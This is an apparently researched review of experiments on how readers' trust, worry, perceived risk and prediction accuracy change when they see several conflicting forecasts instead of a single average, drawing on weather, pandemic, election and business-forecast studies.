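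None of the experiments gives forecasters a reason to keep a forecast that new information suggests is probably wrong. In the first two, students trusted a changed but accurate forecast more than an unchanged but inaccurate one, by 0.29 and 0.19 points. In the third, the difference was 0.10 points and could have been due to chance.

Students could also resolve the contradiction by following the later forecast, and they mostly did. Raising Tuesday's forecast by an inch raised their own estimates by about 0.8 inches, while raising Monday's by an inch raised them by at most 0.13 inches. People who see ten forecasts issued on the same day can't choose the latest one, which may be why they tend to settle near the average. It may also be why reactions to a changed forecast are a poor guide to how people will react to a chart of conflicting ones.

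With more realistic forecasts, larger changes instead went with slightly higher trust. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, used 130 pairs of forecasts from a real snowstorm in the eastern United States, with changes of up to eight inches. Each extra inch of change multiplied the odds of a lower trust rating by 0.93, while each inch of error multiplied them by 1.15. On these figures, a three-inch change would cut the odds of a lower rating by about a fifth, and a three-inch error would raise them by about half.

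Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that large changes alerted people to the uncertainty, as the disagreement between two services seems to have done. But the particular storm may explain the result. Most of the changes were increases, and in 72% of those cases even more snow fell than the second forecast had predicted, so the change seemed to make the forecast more accurate. Only 31% of the changes crossed the closure threshold, compared with at least half in the earlier experiments. The result shows that changing a forecast doesn't always lower trust, but it is weak evidence that changes build trust.

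Half of the 398 participants in the analysis saw a probability of six or more inches alongside each forecast. They trusted the forecasts more than the other half did, and errors reduced their trust slightly less. Forecasters can apparently gain some trust by stating their uncertainty directly. This effect doesn't depend on forecasters disagreeing, so a publisher could get the same benefit by adding a well-tested probability to a single average.

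### When is more trust a good thing?

One could argue that public agencies should choose the display that people trust most, because a forecast is no use to someone who ignores it, and people who trust health officials less are less likely to follow their advice. Padilla and colleagues cite an experiment by Leffrang and Müller in which people estimated future COVID-19 hospitalisations before and after seeing a forecast. Those who saw an ensemble chart moved their estimates towards the forecast less than those who saw a single line or a 95% band. If the forecast is better than most people's guesses, adjusting less leaves their estimates less accurate.

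But extra trust helps only if it goes to reliable forecasts. Suppose one forecaster is right 80% of the time and another 50%, and readers rate their trustworthiness at 60 and 50. A display that raises both ratings by ten points increases trust but doesn't help readers tell the two forecasters apart. Trust that matches reliability would rise for the better forecaster and fall for the worse one. The COVID-19 experiments did not test whether trust matched reliability, because participants rated whole charts and never learned which forecasts had been right.

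Sometimes people should trust forecasts less when the forecasts disagree. The squared-error identity behind averaging implies that the forecasters' mean squared error is at least as large as the variance of their forecasts. If ten forecasts are far apart, most of them must be well off the mark, whatever happens, so a reader is right to lose some faith in the typical forecaster. But the average of the ten could still be very accurate, so disagreement is not by itself a reason to trust the average less. Asking readers how trustworthy a graph is "as a whole" cannot separate these two judgments.

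The effect of disagreement may also depend on whether readers have seen the outcome. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, agreement gave the service an advantage of 0.16 points before the outcome. After it, the averages imply that the service was about 0.05 points worse off with agreement than with disagreement, a gap small enough to be chance. A display that does well at first may therefore lose its advantage once readers have seen a few forecasts fail. This is a particular risk for the single average line, since its readers were more surprised by the outcomes in the experiments by Zou and colleagues. But those researchers asked about trust before they revealed each outcome, and Padilla and colleagues did not reveal the outcome at all. No experiment described here followed trust in an average and in the individual forecasts behind it through a series of accurate and inaccurate forecasts.

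A chart with enough forecasts will nearly always include one close to the outcome, so readers may rarely feel that the chart was wrong. Even if readers still trust the chart after the outcome is known, researchers would need to check whether those readers made better predictions or only gave wider ranges.

### Letting readers control the display

If some readers trust a simple chart and others want to see every model, a publisher could let them choose. Hu, Endert and Xiong (2026), in *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations*, tested this idea with humidity forecasts for two cities. Their interactive charts let people control how much uncertainty they saw, either as confidence intervals or as individual models' predictions. Other charts contained the same information in a fixed form.

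People trusted the charts and the underlying data more when they could interact with them, by 0.67 points on average (p = 0.012), but they were not significantly more confident in their predictions. They also predicted a larger difference between the two cities' future humidity. The conference abstract doesn't show whether this made their predictions more accurate, because it compares the predictions with each other and not with actual humidity.

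The gain in trust was for interactive charts over fixed ones, so it does not show whether people trust an average more than individual forecasts. It could come from readers finding a level of detail they prefer, or simply from having something to click on. Readers who can hide lines could also keep only the forecasts they like, a risk that fixed charts avoid. Some participants in the COVID-19 experiments said they trusted forecasts that matched what they already expected.

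## Whether visible disagreement changes what readers feel

A reader can trust a forecast and still find it upsetting. In the 2022 midterm study, people trusted one display more than another, but it also left them with more negative emotions. The word "feelings" is imprecise here, because a chart can make readers judge a danger as greater without making them more worried, or the reverse.

### Worry, perceived risk and surprise

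Worry is an emotion people feel while looking at a forecast. Perceived risk is a judgment about how likely or severe a bad outcome is. Surprise, in the sense that matters most here, comes only after the outcome is known.

Suppose five forecasters predict 400, 600, 700, 900 and 2,400 flu patients in a city next month, an average of 1,000. Someone who sees all five forecasts may think a terrible month more likely than someone who sees only the average, because one forecaster predicts 2,400. They may also worry less, because the other four forecasts are below 1,000. If 2,000 people then fall ill, someone who saw all five forecasts will probably be less surprised than someone who saw only the average.

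Disagreement could also make people more anxious without changing their estimate of the risk, if they think it means nobody knows what will happen. Or it could comfort them, as it may have comforted Smithson's participants when a bad outcome was very likely.

The evidence is strongest for surprise. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, readers who saw the average line were more surprised by outcomes than readers who saw every forecast. There is less evidence on perceived risk and even less on worry.

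### Perceived risk during the pandemic

The experiments on COVID-19 risk perceptions by Padilla and colleagues come closest to the comparison a publisher needs. In October 2020, they randomly assigned 1,200 Californians to one of eight displays of COVID-19 deaths in the state, about 150 people to each. Half of each group saw weekly deaths and half saw the running total. In December, when deaths in California were rising, they retested some of these displays and tested new ones on 675 people in California and 675 in New York.

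The table shows how much the average rating of risk changed after Californians looked at a chart, on the scale from 1 to 7.

| Display | October 2020 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Past deaths only, no forecast | +0.13 | +0.21 |
| Mean of 35 forecasts | +0.03 | not tested |
| 50% band | −0.03 | +0.26 |
| Three forecasts spanning the 50% band | +0.09 | not tested |
| 95% band | +0.09 | +0.19 (no central line) |
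| Three forecasts spanning the 95% band | +0.09 | not tested |
| Six forecasts | +0.13 | +0.41 |
| All 35 forecasts | +0.14 | not tested |
| Blurred band | not tested | +0.24 |
| Blurred band with a mean line | not tested | +0.23 |

In October, perceived risk rose by 0.10 points more with all 35 forecasts than with their mean. The paper doesn't report a test of that difference. Its other comparisons between displays have standard errors of about 0.05, and a similar error here would give a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.2. So the individual forecasts may have raised perceived risk slightly more than the average did, but the evidence is borderline, and the effect is small compared with the standard deviation of single ratings, which was nearly 2 points.

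The chart with no forecast raised perceived risk about as much as the chart with all 35. If the difference between the mean and the 35 lines is real, the mean line may therefore have calmed people, and the disagreement may not have alarmed them. The three-forecast charts also gave no evidence that separate lines are alarming in themselves. When three lines covered the same range as the 95% band, perceived risk rose by the same amount with the lines as with the band.

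The December result is stronger. Showing six forecasts raised perceived risk by about 0.2 points more than any of the other five displays did, and each difference was statistically significant in the researchers' model. But none of the other displays was a plain average line. Also, a modelling specialist had picked the six forecasts because they made few assumptions, not because they represented the full set. If their predictions were higher than the rest, people may have reacted to that rather than to the disagreement.

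The shape of the past data affected perceived risk at least as much as the way the forecasts were displayed. In October, charts of the running total of deaths, which can never fall, raised perceived risk by an estimated 0.34 points, while charts of weekly deaths, which were then falling, had no clear effect. In December, perceived risk rose more in California, where deaths were climbing steeply, than in New York, where the trend was flatter. A publisher who worries that showing several forecasts will alarm people should probably first consider whether to plot the running total or weekly deaths.

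Padilla and colleagues conclude that charts with six or more forecasts tend to raise perceived risk the most, and they advise communicators to choose a display that suits the public response they want. This advice is uncomfortable when nobody knows how much risk people should perceive. The overall score also combines the chance of infection with the severity of symptoms, and a forecast of deaths in the state gives little information about how ill a 22-year-old would become. The researchers did not ask people how worried they were.

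### Emotions before and after an election

Yang and colleagues measured emotions during the 2022 elections for governor. In October, they surveyed 1,327 people in 15 states before showing them any forecast. Of these, 1,020 returned before election day to see a forecast for their state's race on a website, and 884 returned after the results to see how accurate the forecast had been.

All the forecasts came from the researchers' own statistical model, which combined many polls. The website randomly assigned each visitor one of four ways of drawing its output:

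- a single plot of 100 dots, each standing for one possible election result
- two dot plots, one for each candidate
- two shaded intervals, one for each candidate
- a one-minute animation in which balls fell through rows of pegs, as in the television game Plinko, and piled up into a distribution.

No visitor saw two forecasters disagree, so the study bears only indirectly on the choice between an average and individual forecasts.

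Seeing a forecast did not generally upset people. When it favoured the Democratic candidate, negative emotions fell by 0.30 points on the seven-point scale compared with the first survey, while positive emotions rose by 0.35 and surprise by 0.74. When the forecast favoured the Republican, negative emotions barely changed and the rise in surprise was smaller and uncertain. These comparisons lack a group that returned without seeing a forecast, so answering closer to the election, and on a website, could account for some of the change.

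That result contrasts with what people remember. In a preliminary survey of 134 voters who had used forecast websites in 2016 or 2020, 59% recalled the forecasts causing negative emotions, and 26% recalled positive ones. Those were presidential elections, which usually matter more to people than a governor's race.

Emotion ratings mostly differed by about a third of a point or less between displays. When a Republican was the favourite, the two intervals produced more negative emotion than the falling balls, by 0.28 points (95% credible interval 0.04 to 0.50). They also produced more cognitive trust, by 0.29 points, and may have caused less surprise. They had a larger effect on intention to vote, which was 0.78 points higher among people who saw them than among people who saw the single dot plot.

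Democrats felt worse about a predicted Republican win than Republicans felt about a predicted Democratic one. The single dot plot widened the emotional gap between the parties, while the two dot plots seemed to narrow it, possibly because people found them confusing. Yang and colleagues suggest that showing several forecasts might be worth trying, with care. Partisans could take comfort from whichever forecast favours their candidate or dread the one that doesn't, and the study gives little basis for predicting which reaction is more likely.

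Nevada was the only one of the 15 states where the model's favourite lost. The researchers estimated that the wrong forecast there reduced positive emotions by 0.54 points, increased negative emotions by 0.51 and increased surprise by 0.43, compared with a correct one. These effects are larger than most of the differences between displays. Similarly, in the snow experiments, a forecast's accuracy affected trust more than agreement did. But the Nevada result comes from one state, and people may have been reacting to the winner as much as to the forecast being wrong.

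The averaged negative score combines anger and sadness, but they may affect turnout in opposite ways. After the election, 99 responses described loss, regret or anger as a reason to vote next time, while 34 described sadness, tiredness or hopelessness as a reason not to.

### Do people fix on the most alarming estimate?

A publisher might still fear that readers who see several forecasts will focus on the worst. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) studied this with pairs of conflicting risk estimates in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*. They asked 646 people recruited at a mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, to imagine moving to one of two areas where pollution caused disease. In Area A, two studies gave different estimates, such as 110 and 240 cases of nerve disease per million people. Area B had one known risk, which a computer program adjusted until each person found the two areas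 equally attractive.

Someone who weighted both studies equally and did not mind the uncertainty would answer 175. The average answers depended heavily on the order in which the estimates appeared.

| Estimates, in the order shown | No dates given | Second study described as later |
|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | 191 | 197 |
| 240, then 110 | 170 | 159 |
| Average of the two orders | 181 | 178 |

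People gave extra weight to whichever estimate came second. Averaged across the two orders, their answers leaned towards the higher estimate by only 3 to 6 cases per million, which could be due to chance. With a narrower pair, 150 and 200, the average answer was about 178 in either order, slightly above the midpoint of 175, so people may lean a little towards the higher estimate even without an order effect.

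A minority reacted much more strongly than the average. When 240 came second, without dates, 13 of 58 people treated Area A as if its risk were 240, while the median answer was 180. If readers of forecasts behave the same way, most will settle near the middle, but a noticeable number may respond as though the worst forecast were the only one.

Another part of the study is similar to showing readers a chart of the average with the individual forecasts around it. The researchers told people that the average estimate for a fatal lymph cancer was 130 cases per million, and also gave the highest and lowest estimates. People judged the risk to be greater when the estimates ran from 125 to 155 than when they ran from 105 to 135, so stating the average did not fully cancel the effect of an unusually high estimate.

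These answers reflect choices as well as beliefs. Someone might think Area A's risk was probably 175 and still accept a known risk of 190 to avoid the uncertainty. The setting was also unusually calm. *Incorporating Uncertainty in Risk Communication* (Viscusi and Magat, 1991), a draft report to the US Environmental Protection Agency on the same research, explains that the researchers described both areas as safer than people's present homes to avoid alarming them. The researchers found no sign that people gave the studies more weight than a rational learner could.

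*Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1999) later pointed to a stronger reaction. It found that people gave disproportionate weight to the higher estimate, whatever its source, particularly when experts disagreed. Smokers did this less than non-smokers, so the reaction may depend on how people already live with risk.

People can also respond to conflicting forecasts by giving less weight to all of them. Cameron (2002), in *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, asked 608 college students to predict their region's average temperature for 2011–2020. The students then saw one forecast attributed to government scientists and another attributed to environmental groups, and could revise their own. The further apart the two forecasts were, the more weight the students gave to their original guess. If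 feelings follow beliefs, disagreement might leave readers about as anxious or calm as they were before.

Cameron found no "alarmist learning" on average, but the study defines the term narrowly as giving outside forecasts a combined weight greater than one. A student could give them a combined weight of one or less and still favour the hotter forecast, so the result doesn't contradict the 1999 finding.

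These findings may not hold for a chart with dozens of lines. When readers see two estimates, the higher one is half the evidence, but the highest of 35 forecasts may be an obvious outlier. A chart also shows all the forecasts at once, which should weaken the order effect. The October 2020 experiment allows a rough check. If readers fixed on the most alarming line, 35 forecasts should have raised perceived risk more than six did, since a larger set will usually include more extreme predictions. The increases were almost identical, at 0.14 and 0.13. In the snow experiment with two simultaneous forecasts, students' estimates leaned only very slightly towards the higher one. The worst forecast may plausibly have a small influence on readers, but it seems unlikely to cause widespread panic.

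### An experiment on worry

Two other pandemic studies asked about worry but did not vary whether forecasters agreed. In *Interpreting time-series COVID data*, 551 people in the United States and Canada saw nine simulated weeks of case counts and rated their concern about infection after each week. Just before Thanksgiving 2020, *Narrative visualizations* compared anecdotes, static charts and narrative charts, and asked people about their concerns and holiday plans.

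Of the experiments on emotion and perceived risk described here, only the one from October 2020 showed some people an average and others all the forecasts behind it, and it measured perceived risk but not emotion. A better test would randomly assign each person to one of four kinds of display: the average, the average with a band showing the disagreement, the individual forecasts, or the average drawn over the individual forecasts. The forecasts would be about something that could affect the participants, such as flu in their own city.

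The researchers would need pairs of forecast sets with the same average, one tightly grouped and one widely spread. People who saw only the average would see identical charts, so any difference between their ratings of the two would be due to chance. Any extra difference among people who saw the individual forecasts would be the effect of visible disagreement. Some sets should have a high outlier and others a low outlier the same distance from the average. If people focus on the worst forecast, the high outlier would raise worry more than the low outlier reduced it.

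Participants would rate their worry and their perceived risk separately, before and after seeing the chart. They would then learn the outcome, rate their surprise, and rate their worry again. The outcomes should include ordinary weeks as well as weeks when the forecasts failed. If the effect on perceived risk is as small as the 0.10 points in October 2020, and the ratings vary as much as they did then, the experiment would need roughly 320 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is about twice as many as Padilla and colleagues had.

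## Whether readers predict better from the average or the individual forecasts

Readers who see only an average can copy it, but those who see several conflicting forecasts have to turn them into one prediction. They can average the forecasts by eye, pick one, give more weight to those that seem plausible, or discard the outliers and average the rest.

The five flu forecasts of 400, 600, 700, 900 and 2,400 patients show how much the choice matters. In the table, the reader who weights the forecasts by plausibility gives 10% to 400, 25% to 600, 30% each to 700 and 900, and 5% to 2,400.

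| Strategy | Prediction | Miss if 750 people fall ill | Miss if 2,000 fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all five | 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Pick the middle forecast | 700 | 50 | 1,300 |
| Pick one at random | 400 to 2,400 | 470 on average | 1,160 on average |
| Weight by plausibility | 790 | 40 | 1,210 |
| Discard 2,400 and average the rest | 650 | 100 | 1,350 |

If 750 people fall ill, readers who discount the highest forecast predict much better than the average forecast does. If 2,000 fall ill, they do worse than the average. Readers who pick a forecast at random do worse than the average in either case. Seeing the individual forecasts therefore helps readers only if they can tell when to take the high one seriously.

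Readers who discard outliers usually decide what counts as one after seeing the numbers. *Combining forecasts*, a guide for forecasters, instead recommends a trimmed mean when there are five or more forecasts. A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts, so here it would drop 400 as well as 2,400 and give an average of 733.

In *Striking a Balance*, people who saw the average line predicted about as accurately as people who saw every forecast. People who saw eight representative forecasts were somewhat more accurate than either group.

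### Averaging by eye or picking a winner

Padilla and colleagues studied these strategies in their 2026 experiments with charts of two or four forecasts, some in close agreement and some far apart. Each experiment had 500 participants, who predicted hypothetical future events from one of five kinds of display:

- a median for each forecast
- a 95% confidence interval for each
- a band based on each forecast's standard deviation
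- a density plot, with a curve that is higher where outcomes are more likely
- a hypothetical outcome plot, an animation that shows one possible outcome after another.

The researchers analysed 18 strategies, along with participants' written answers. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye. Others took a "winner-takes-all" approach, choosing the forecast they thought most likely and ignoring the rest. Padilla and colleagues point out that a rational agent would not do this, because the other forecasts also contain information.

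Some participants relied on features of the drawing, such as the point where two curves crossed or the short strokes at the ends of an interval. Suppose one forecaster predicts 10°C with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and another predicts 20°C with a standard deviation of 4. Their bell curves cross at about 12.5°C, while the average is 15°C. Both forecasters consider 12.5°C unlikely, so readers have little reason to choose it, even though it stands out on the chart. If the two curves had the same width, they would cross at the average, and choosing the crossing point would do no harm.

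*How Do Viewers Synthesize Conflicting Information from Data Visualizations?* (2022) gives a rough idea of how common averaging is. Participants saw two data charts that showed the same relationship with different slopes, then estimated the slope. Almost 30% said they had used an average or some other mental model. Many favoured one chart, sometimes because they thought the article around it was more truthful. Readers of rival forecasts may likewise favour a forecaster they have heard of.

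People may also pick one forecast because they want to be exactly right. INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* describes research by Berkeley Dietvorst, who found that many people care more about this than about keeping their average error small. In the hospital example, half the forecasts are near 200 patients and half are near 800, so the average of 500 is almost certain to be wrong.

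When two forecasts conflict, predicting one of them can be as accurate on average as predicting their midpoint. If the outcome is equally likely to be 200 or 800, a reader who predicts 200 is off by either 0 or 600, and a reader who predicts 500 is always off by 300, so both have an average error of 300. Predicting the midpoint is better only if one error of 600 is worse than two errors of 300, as it often is for a hospital.

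### Choosing how many forecasts to see

Readers can also decide how many forecasts to look at before they predict. Matzen, Stites and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, asked 192 online workers to act as electric grid operators in an area with high fire danger. Participants had to shut off a circuit if they thought the wind would exceed 50 miles per hour, because strong wind can blow down live power lines. Each of the 34 trials began with one wind-speed forecast, and participants could add up to 19 more, one click at a time.

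In the groups that saw extra forecasts for free, a correct decision earned 5 cents, shutting off the circuit cost 2 cents, and leaving it on when the wind exceeded 50 miles per hour cost 10 cents. If the chance of such wind is p, shutting the circuit off earns 5p − 2 cents on average and leaving it on earns 5(1 − p) − 10p cents, so shutting it off is better when p is above 35%. Participants did not know this threshold, but the researchers had told them to treat the share of the 20 forecasts above 50 miles per hour as the chance of exceeding that speed.

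These participants usually looked at five or six forecasts. They looked at more when a quarter or half of the full set crossed the threshold than when nearly all or none did, so they sought more information when the decision was hard. Whether they saw the highest, the lowest or the most average forecast first had no detectable effect on their decisions. They had all seen the same three forecasts after two clicks, so the order had little chance to affect their decisions.

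Other groups could buy extra forecasts for 1 cent each, and their rewards and penalties were larger to make buying worthwhile. They bought far fewer than the researchers expected, and many guessed after seeing only the first. People who saw the lowest forecast first shut off the circuit less often than those who saw the highest first. Compared with people who saw extra forecasts for free, the paying groups shut off the circuit too often when the risk was low and too rarely when it was high.

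Some participants in the group that saw the lowest forecast first rarely bought another, although seeing the highest forecast would have cost them only one cent. When the wind exceeded 50 miles per hour, they had left the circuit on 69% of the time, compared with 34% for the rest of their group. Their bonuses averaged minus 15 cents, while the others averaged 81 cents. They may have been less careful in general.

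Matzen and colleagues conclude that a small set of forecasts leads to better decisions than one. However, they did not test a computed average, and one extreme forecast is a much worse guide than an average of 20. The experiment also suggests that if publishers show one forecast and put the others behind a button, even that small effort may stop readers from looking. An average is also a poor tool for the prediction used in the experiment. If 40% of the forecasts exceed 50 miles per hour, the average will probably be below 50, even though the operator should shut off the circuit.

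### When the second forecast is lower

Readers who weight forecasts by plausibility need some way to judge it. Roggeveen and Johar (2004), in *Integration of Discrepant Sales Forecasts*, found that people use a misleading clue. In the first of five main experiments, 58 students imagined managing an online grocery company. One market research firm projected sales of 651,600 units, with a typical margin of error of 2%. A second firm, with a margin of 10%, projected either 195,480 or 1,107,720 units, which are equally far from the first firm's projection.

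The researchers' standard was to weight each projection by one divided by its margin of error, which gives the second projection (1/10) ÷ (1/2 + 1/10), or about 17% of the weight. When the second projection was higher than the first, participants' estimates did not differ significantly from this standard. When it was lower, they gave it more than three-quarters of the weight and predicted sales of about 300,000, well below both the standard answer of 575,000 and the simple average of 424,000.

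The table shows how well the result replicated in the other experiments. A range in a cell covers participants who were given different instructions or judged different products.

| Experiment | Participants | Standard weight on the second projection | Actual weight when it was lower | Actual weight when it was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Online groceries | 58 students | 17% | 76–78% | 23–28% |
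| 2. Hybrid cars | 59 students | 17% | 49–68% | 8–23% |
| 3. Business simulation | 37 MBA students | 24% | 55–72% | 23–31% |
| 4. Good or bad news | 120 students | 17% | 49–74% | 16–40% |
| 5. No range given | part of a group of 114 students | 29% | 44% | 15% |

Simple caution does not explain why participants leaned too far towards the lower figure. In the second experiment, they did so even when the instructions warned that underestimating sales would be costly. In the fourth, some participants forecast failed deliveries, and they also leaned towards the lower figure, although it was good news.

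Roggeveen and Johar think people who have no other information imagine a range from zero to the highest figure they have seen. A second, lower projection falls inside that range and seems realistic, while the first is at the edge and seems extreme. The fifth experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers stated a maximum far above the first projection, participants gave more weight to a second projection that was higher than to one that was lower. Only five of the 114 participants mentioned the range when they explained their estimates, so most were probably unaware of its influence.

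The size of the bias depends on what the margins mean. If 10% means 10% of the projection, the second firm's low figure has a margin of about 19,500 units, not much wider than the first firm's 13,000. The same rule would then give the low figure 40% of the weight. Participants in the first, second and fourth experiments still gave it more than that, but their answers look less unreasonable. The third experiment mostly avoids this ambiguity because its projections were much closer together, and the MBA students still leaned heavily towards the lower one.

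The bias might also be weaker on a chart, where readers see all the forecasts at once. When the researchers printed both projections on one page, participants moved about 35% of the way towards a lower second figure and 12% of the way towards a higher one. When other participants gave an estimate after each projection, they moved 72% of the way towards a lower second figure and 17% towards a higher one.

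### Why people undervalue averaging

Many people do not realise that averaging reduces error. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, found that people often expect the average of two judges' estimates to be no more accurate than the average judge. These people seem to think that averaging a good forecast with a bad one gives a mediocre forecast.

When two forecasts miss in the same direction, their average is no more accurate than the individual forecasts are on average, because averaging cannot remove a shared error. But if the forecasts are 600 and 900 and the outcome is 700, one is too low and the other too high. They miss by 100 and 200, or 150 on average, while their average of 750 misses by only 50.

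Larrick and Soll say that two estimates "bracket" the truth when they fall on either side of it. If error is measured as distance from the truth, the average of two estimates is never less accurate than the average judge, and it is always more accurate when the estimates bracket the truth. In their experiments, people were less likely to underestimate averaging when bracketing was more frequent or easier to see. A publisher could make bracketing easier to see by redrawing old forecasts with the actual outcome marked among them. Larrick and Soll did not test such a chart, but they suggest that everyday life gives people few opportunities to learn the benefits of averaging.

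Even readers who see an average may give it too little weight. In *Lay statistics and advice taking* (2019), 172 online workers guessed people's ages from photographs and could revise their guesses after seeing either one person's advice or the average of three people's. The number of advisers made only a small difference to how far workers revised, and those who understood averaging better were no more sensitive to that number. A publisher that prints an average of 30 forecasts should therefore not expect readers to treat it as much better than one person's opinion. But the wording could matter, and the study did not test professional forecasts.

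### Two forecasters who both think rain is likely

Across eight studies with 7,334 participants, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found that people tend to average forecasters' numerical probabilities but are more likely to add up verbal ones. If two advisers both say that an event is "likely", people tend to conclude that it is "very likely".

*Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) gives an example from these studies. When two advisers put the chance that a stock would rise at 60% to 69%, most people thought that range was right. When both advisers called a rise "rather likely", many people concluded that it was "quite likely" or "very likely". Similarly, two forecasts of "rather unlikely" led people towards "quite unlikely".

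Readers are sometimes right to predict a higher chance than either of two forecasters gives. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% chance of rain, and the two forecasters use completely separate evidence. Either forecaster's evidence alone would raise the chance to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Together they raise the odds to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance. If both forecasters use the same satellite data, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 60%. Readers should therefore combine forecasts, whether in words or numbers, according to how independent the evidence is.

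Strueder and Windschitl note that earlier research often found people insensitive to whether advisers were independent, though most of it used numerical forecasts. Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* reports that Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several explanations for why people respond differently to verbal and numerical forecasts, but found strong support for none. They thought it unlikely that people saw a second verbal forecast as more informative than a second numerical one.

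This is a reason for publishers to print numbers when they show individual forecasts. If five epidemic modellers each call a winter wave "likely", readers could come away almost certain of it, even if all five used the same case counts. A single combined statement that a wave is likely would avoid the repetition.

### Seeing other people's estimates

In an experiment published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues in Zurich asked 144 students to estimate facts, such as geographical figures and crime statistics, five times in a row. Between rounds, some students saw the average of their group's estimates, others saw every member's estimate, and the rest saw neither.

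Learning what others thought drew the students' estimates closer together, and the students became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, so the range would have been a poorer guide for an outsider.

In a published reply, the psychologist Simon Farrell pointed out that the individual students' estimates had become more accurate. The Zurich team answered that individuals can improve while the group develops "collective tunnel vision". Both points can be true because, by the error identity, the individuals' mean squared error has to fall if their estimates move closer together while the average stays equally accurate.

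Farrell's measure is more relevant to newspaper readers, who want to make good predictions and aren't responsible for keeping the crowd's estimates diverse. The Zurich team's concern applies more to forecasters, who could all move their forecasts towards a published average and leave later averages with less independent information. But the students were estimating known facts, not future events, and the other estimates they saw came from fellow students. The dispute was also about whether seeing others' answers helps at all, so it doesn't settle whether an average helps more than a full list.

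*Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (Chen, 2023), a University of Pennsylvania thesis, analysed predictions by 518 members of the public on real forecasting questions about atmospheric carbon dioxide, the US poverty rate and the number of armed conflicts not involving governments. After making their own forecasts, participants saw forecasts and reasons that supposedly came from five teammates but that Chen had adapted from experts' answers. Some participants saw forecasts that largely agreed, while others saw forecasts that differed. All participants could then revise their predictions.

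Teammates' diversity had no significant main effect on accuracy. The typical one-year carbon dioxide forecast missed by 4.2 parts per million among people with similar teammates and by 4.1 among those with diverse ones. The misses were 0.99 and 1.02 percentage points for poverty, and 4.4 and 4.2 for conflicts.

Most participants ignored their teammates. They revised 9.7% of their forecasts when the teammates agreed with one another and 6.7% when they differed, a statistically significant difference. Because more than 90% of forecasts did not change, any effect on accuracy would have been hard to detect. The results suggest that people are slightly more willing to revise towards forecasters who agree with one another, which is a problem if those forecasters share an error.

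Shared errors were large in this group. The participants' first forecasts of carbon dioxide averaged 422 parts per million, and the actual figure was 418.2. Someone who copied that average would have missed by 3.8, barely better than the typical participant's 4.1. Many forecasts clustered at 420 and 425. Chen suggests this may be because 425 was the top label on the chart's vertical axis. The explanation is speculative, but it fits Roggeveen and Johar's finding that the range people have in mind affects which numbers seem plausible.

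Chen also asked participants how warmly they felt towards political groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen similar forecasts rated conservatives at 46.3, compared with 40.4 among those who had seen diverse forecasts. They also rated liberals (53.4 against 49.6) and moderates (60.1 against 57.0) more warmly, but those differences could be due to chance. Because Chen measured warmth only after the task, agreement between forecasts might have made people warmer, or disagreement might have made them cooler. The evidence for either is weak, since only one of the three differences was statistically significant.

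### When readers can beat the average

A little algebra shows what a reader has to do to beat the average. Call the average forecast m, the outcome y, and the reader's guess m + d, where d is how far the reader departs from the average. The squared error of the guess is:

(m + d − y)² = (m − y)² − 2d(y − m) + d²

The first term on the right is the average's squared error. The reader predicts better than the average only if d points towards the outcome and is less than twice the average's error. In the flu example, the average was 1,000, so if 750 people fall ill, any guess between 500 and 1,000 is closer.

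If readers' departures from the average forecast (d) have nothing to do with the outcome, the middle term averages to zero over many predictions, and their squared error rises by the average of d². Seeing the individual forecasts then makes their predictions worse. To benefit from them, readers need some information about which forecasts to trust and need to use it consistently.

*Predicting elections* (Graefe, 2018) shows how hard it is even for experts to improve on an average. It compared 452 expert forecasts of the popular vote in four US presidential elections with the polling average from the same day. Experts correctly predicted whether the polls were too high or too low in 62% of cases, but the typical expert's error was still 7% larger than that of the polling average. An expert who adjusts in the right direction can still be less accurate than the polls by adjusting too much, and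 the minority who adjusted in the wrong direction also raised the typical error.

Experiments in which people combined forecasts by judgment had similar results. *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts*, which used 68 monthly data series, found that averaging people's forecasts worked far better than combining them by unsystematic judgment. Fischer and Harvey (1999), in another paper called *Combining forecasts*, tested what information people would need to do better. In their first experiment, people learned the outcome after each prediction. They came to weight the forecasters appropriately but still did not significantly beat the simple average, because they applied the weights inconsistently. A method called bootstrapping removed this inconsistency by replacing each person with a formula based on that person's own past judgments. The formulas beat the average.

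In two further experiments, participants saw each forecaster's average percentage error, updated after every period. They now predicted more accurately than the simple average, without using a formula. This is the best evidence that people can make good use of individual forecasts, but the forecasters' track records made the difference, and most public forecast charts leave them out.

Huang, Broomell and Golman explain in *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* that weighting forecasters by their track records is not certain to beat a simple average, because a limited number of past forecasts gives only a rough estimate of each forecaster's skill. Conditions can also change, as they did for the COVID-19 model Karlen-pypm during the Delta wave.

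Readers may also know something the forecasters do not. *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts* (Harvey, 2005) recommends averaging judgmental and statistical forecasts rather than combining them by judgment. Harvey adds that adjusting a statistical forecast is more likely to work for people who know the subject well, have information the forecast left out, and keep records of how their past adjustments turned out. A hospital manager who knows that a nearby hospital is about to close could sensibly raise an average forecast of admissions. The manager could do that with the average alone, and the individual forecasts would help only if they showed that some forecasters had already allowed for the closure.

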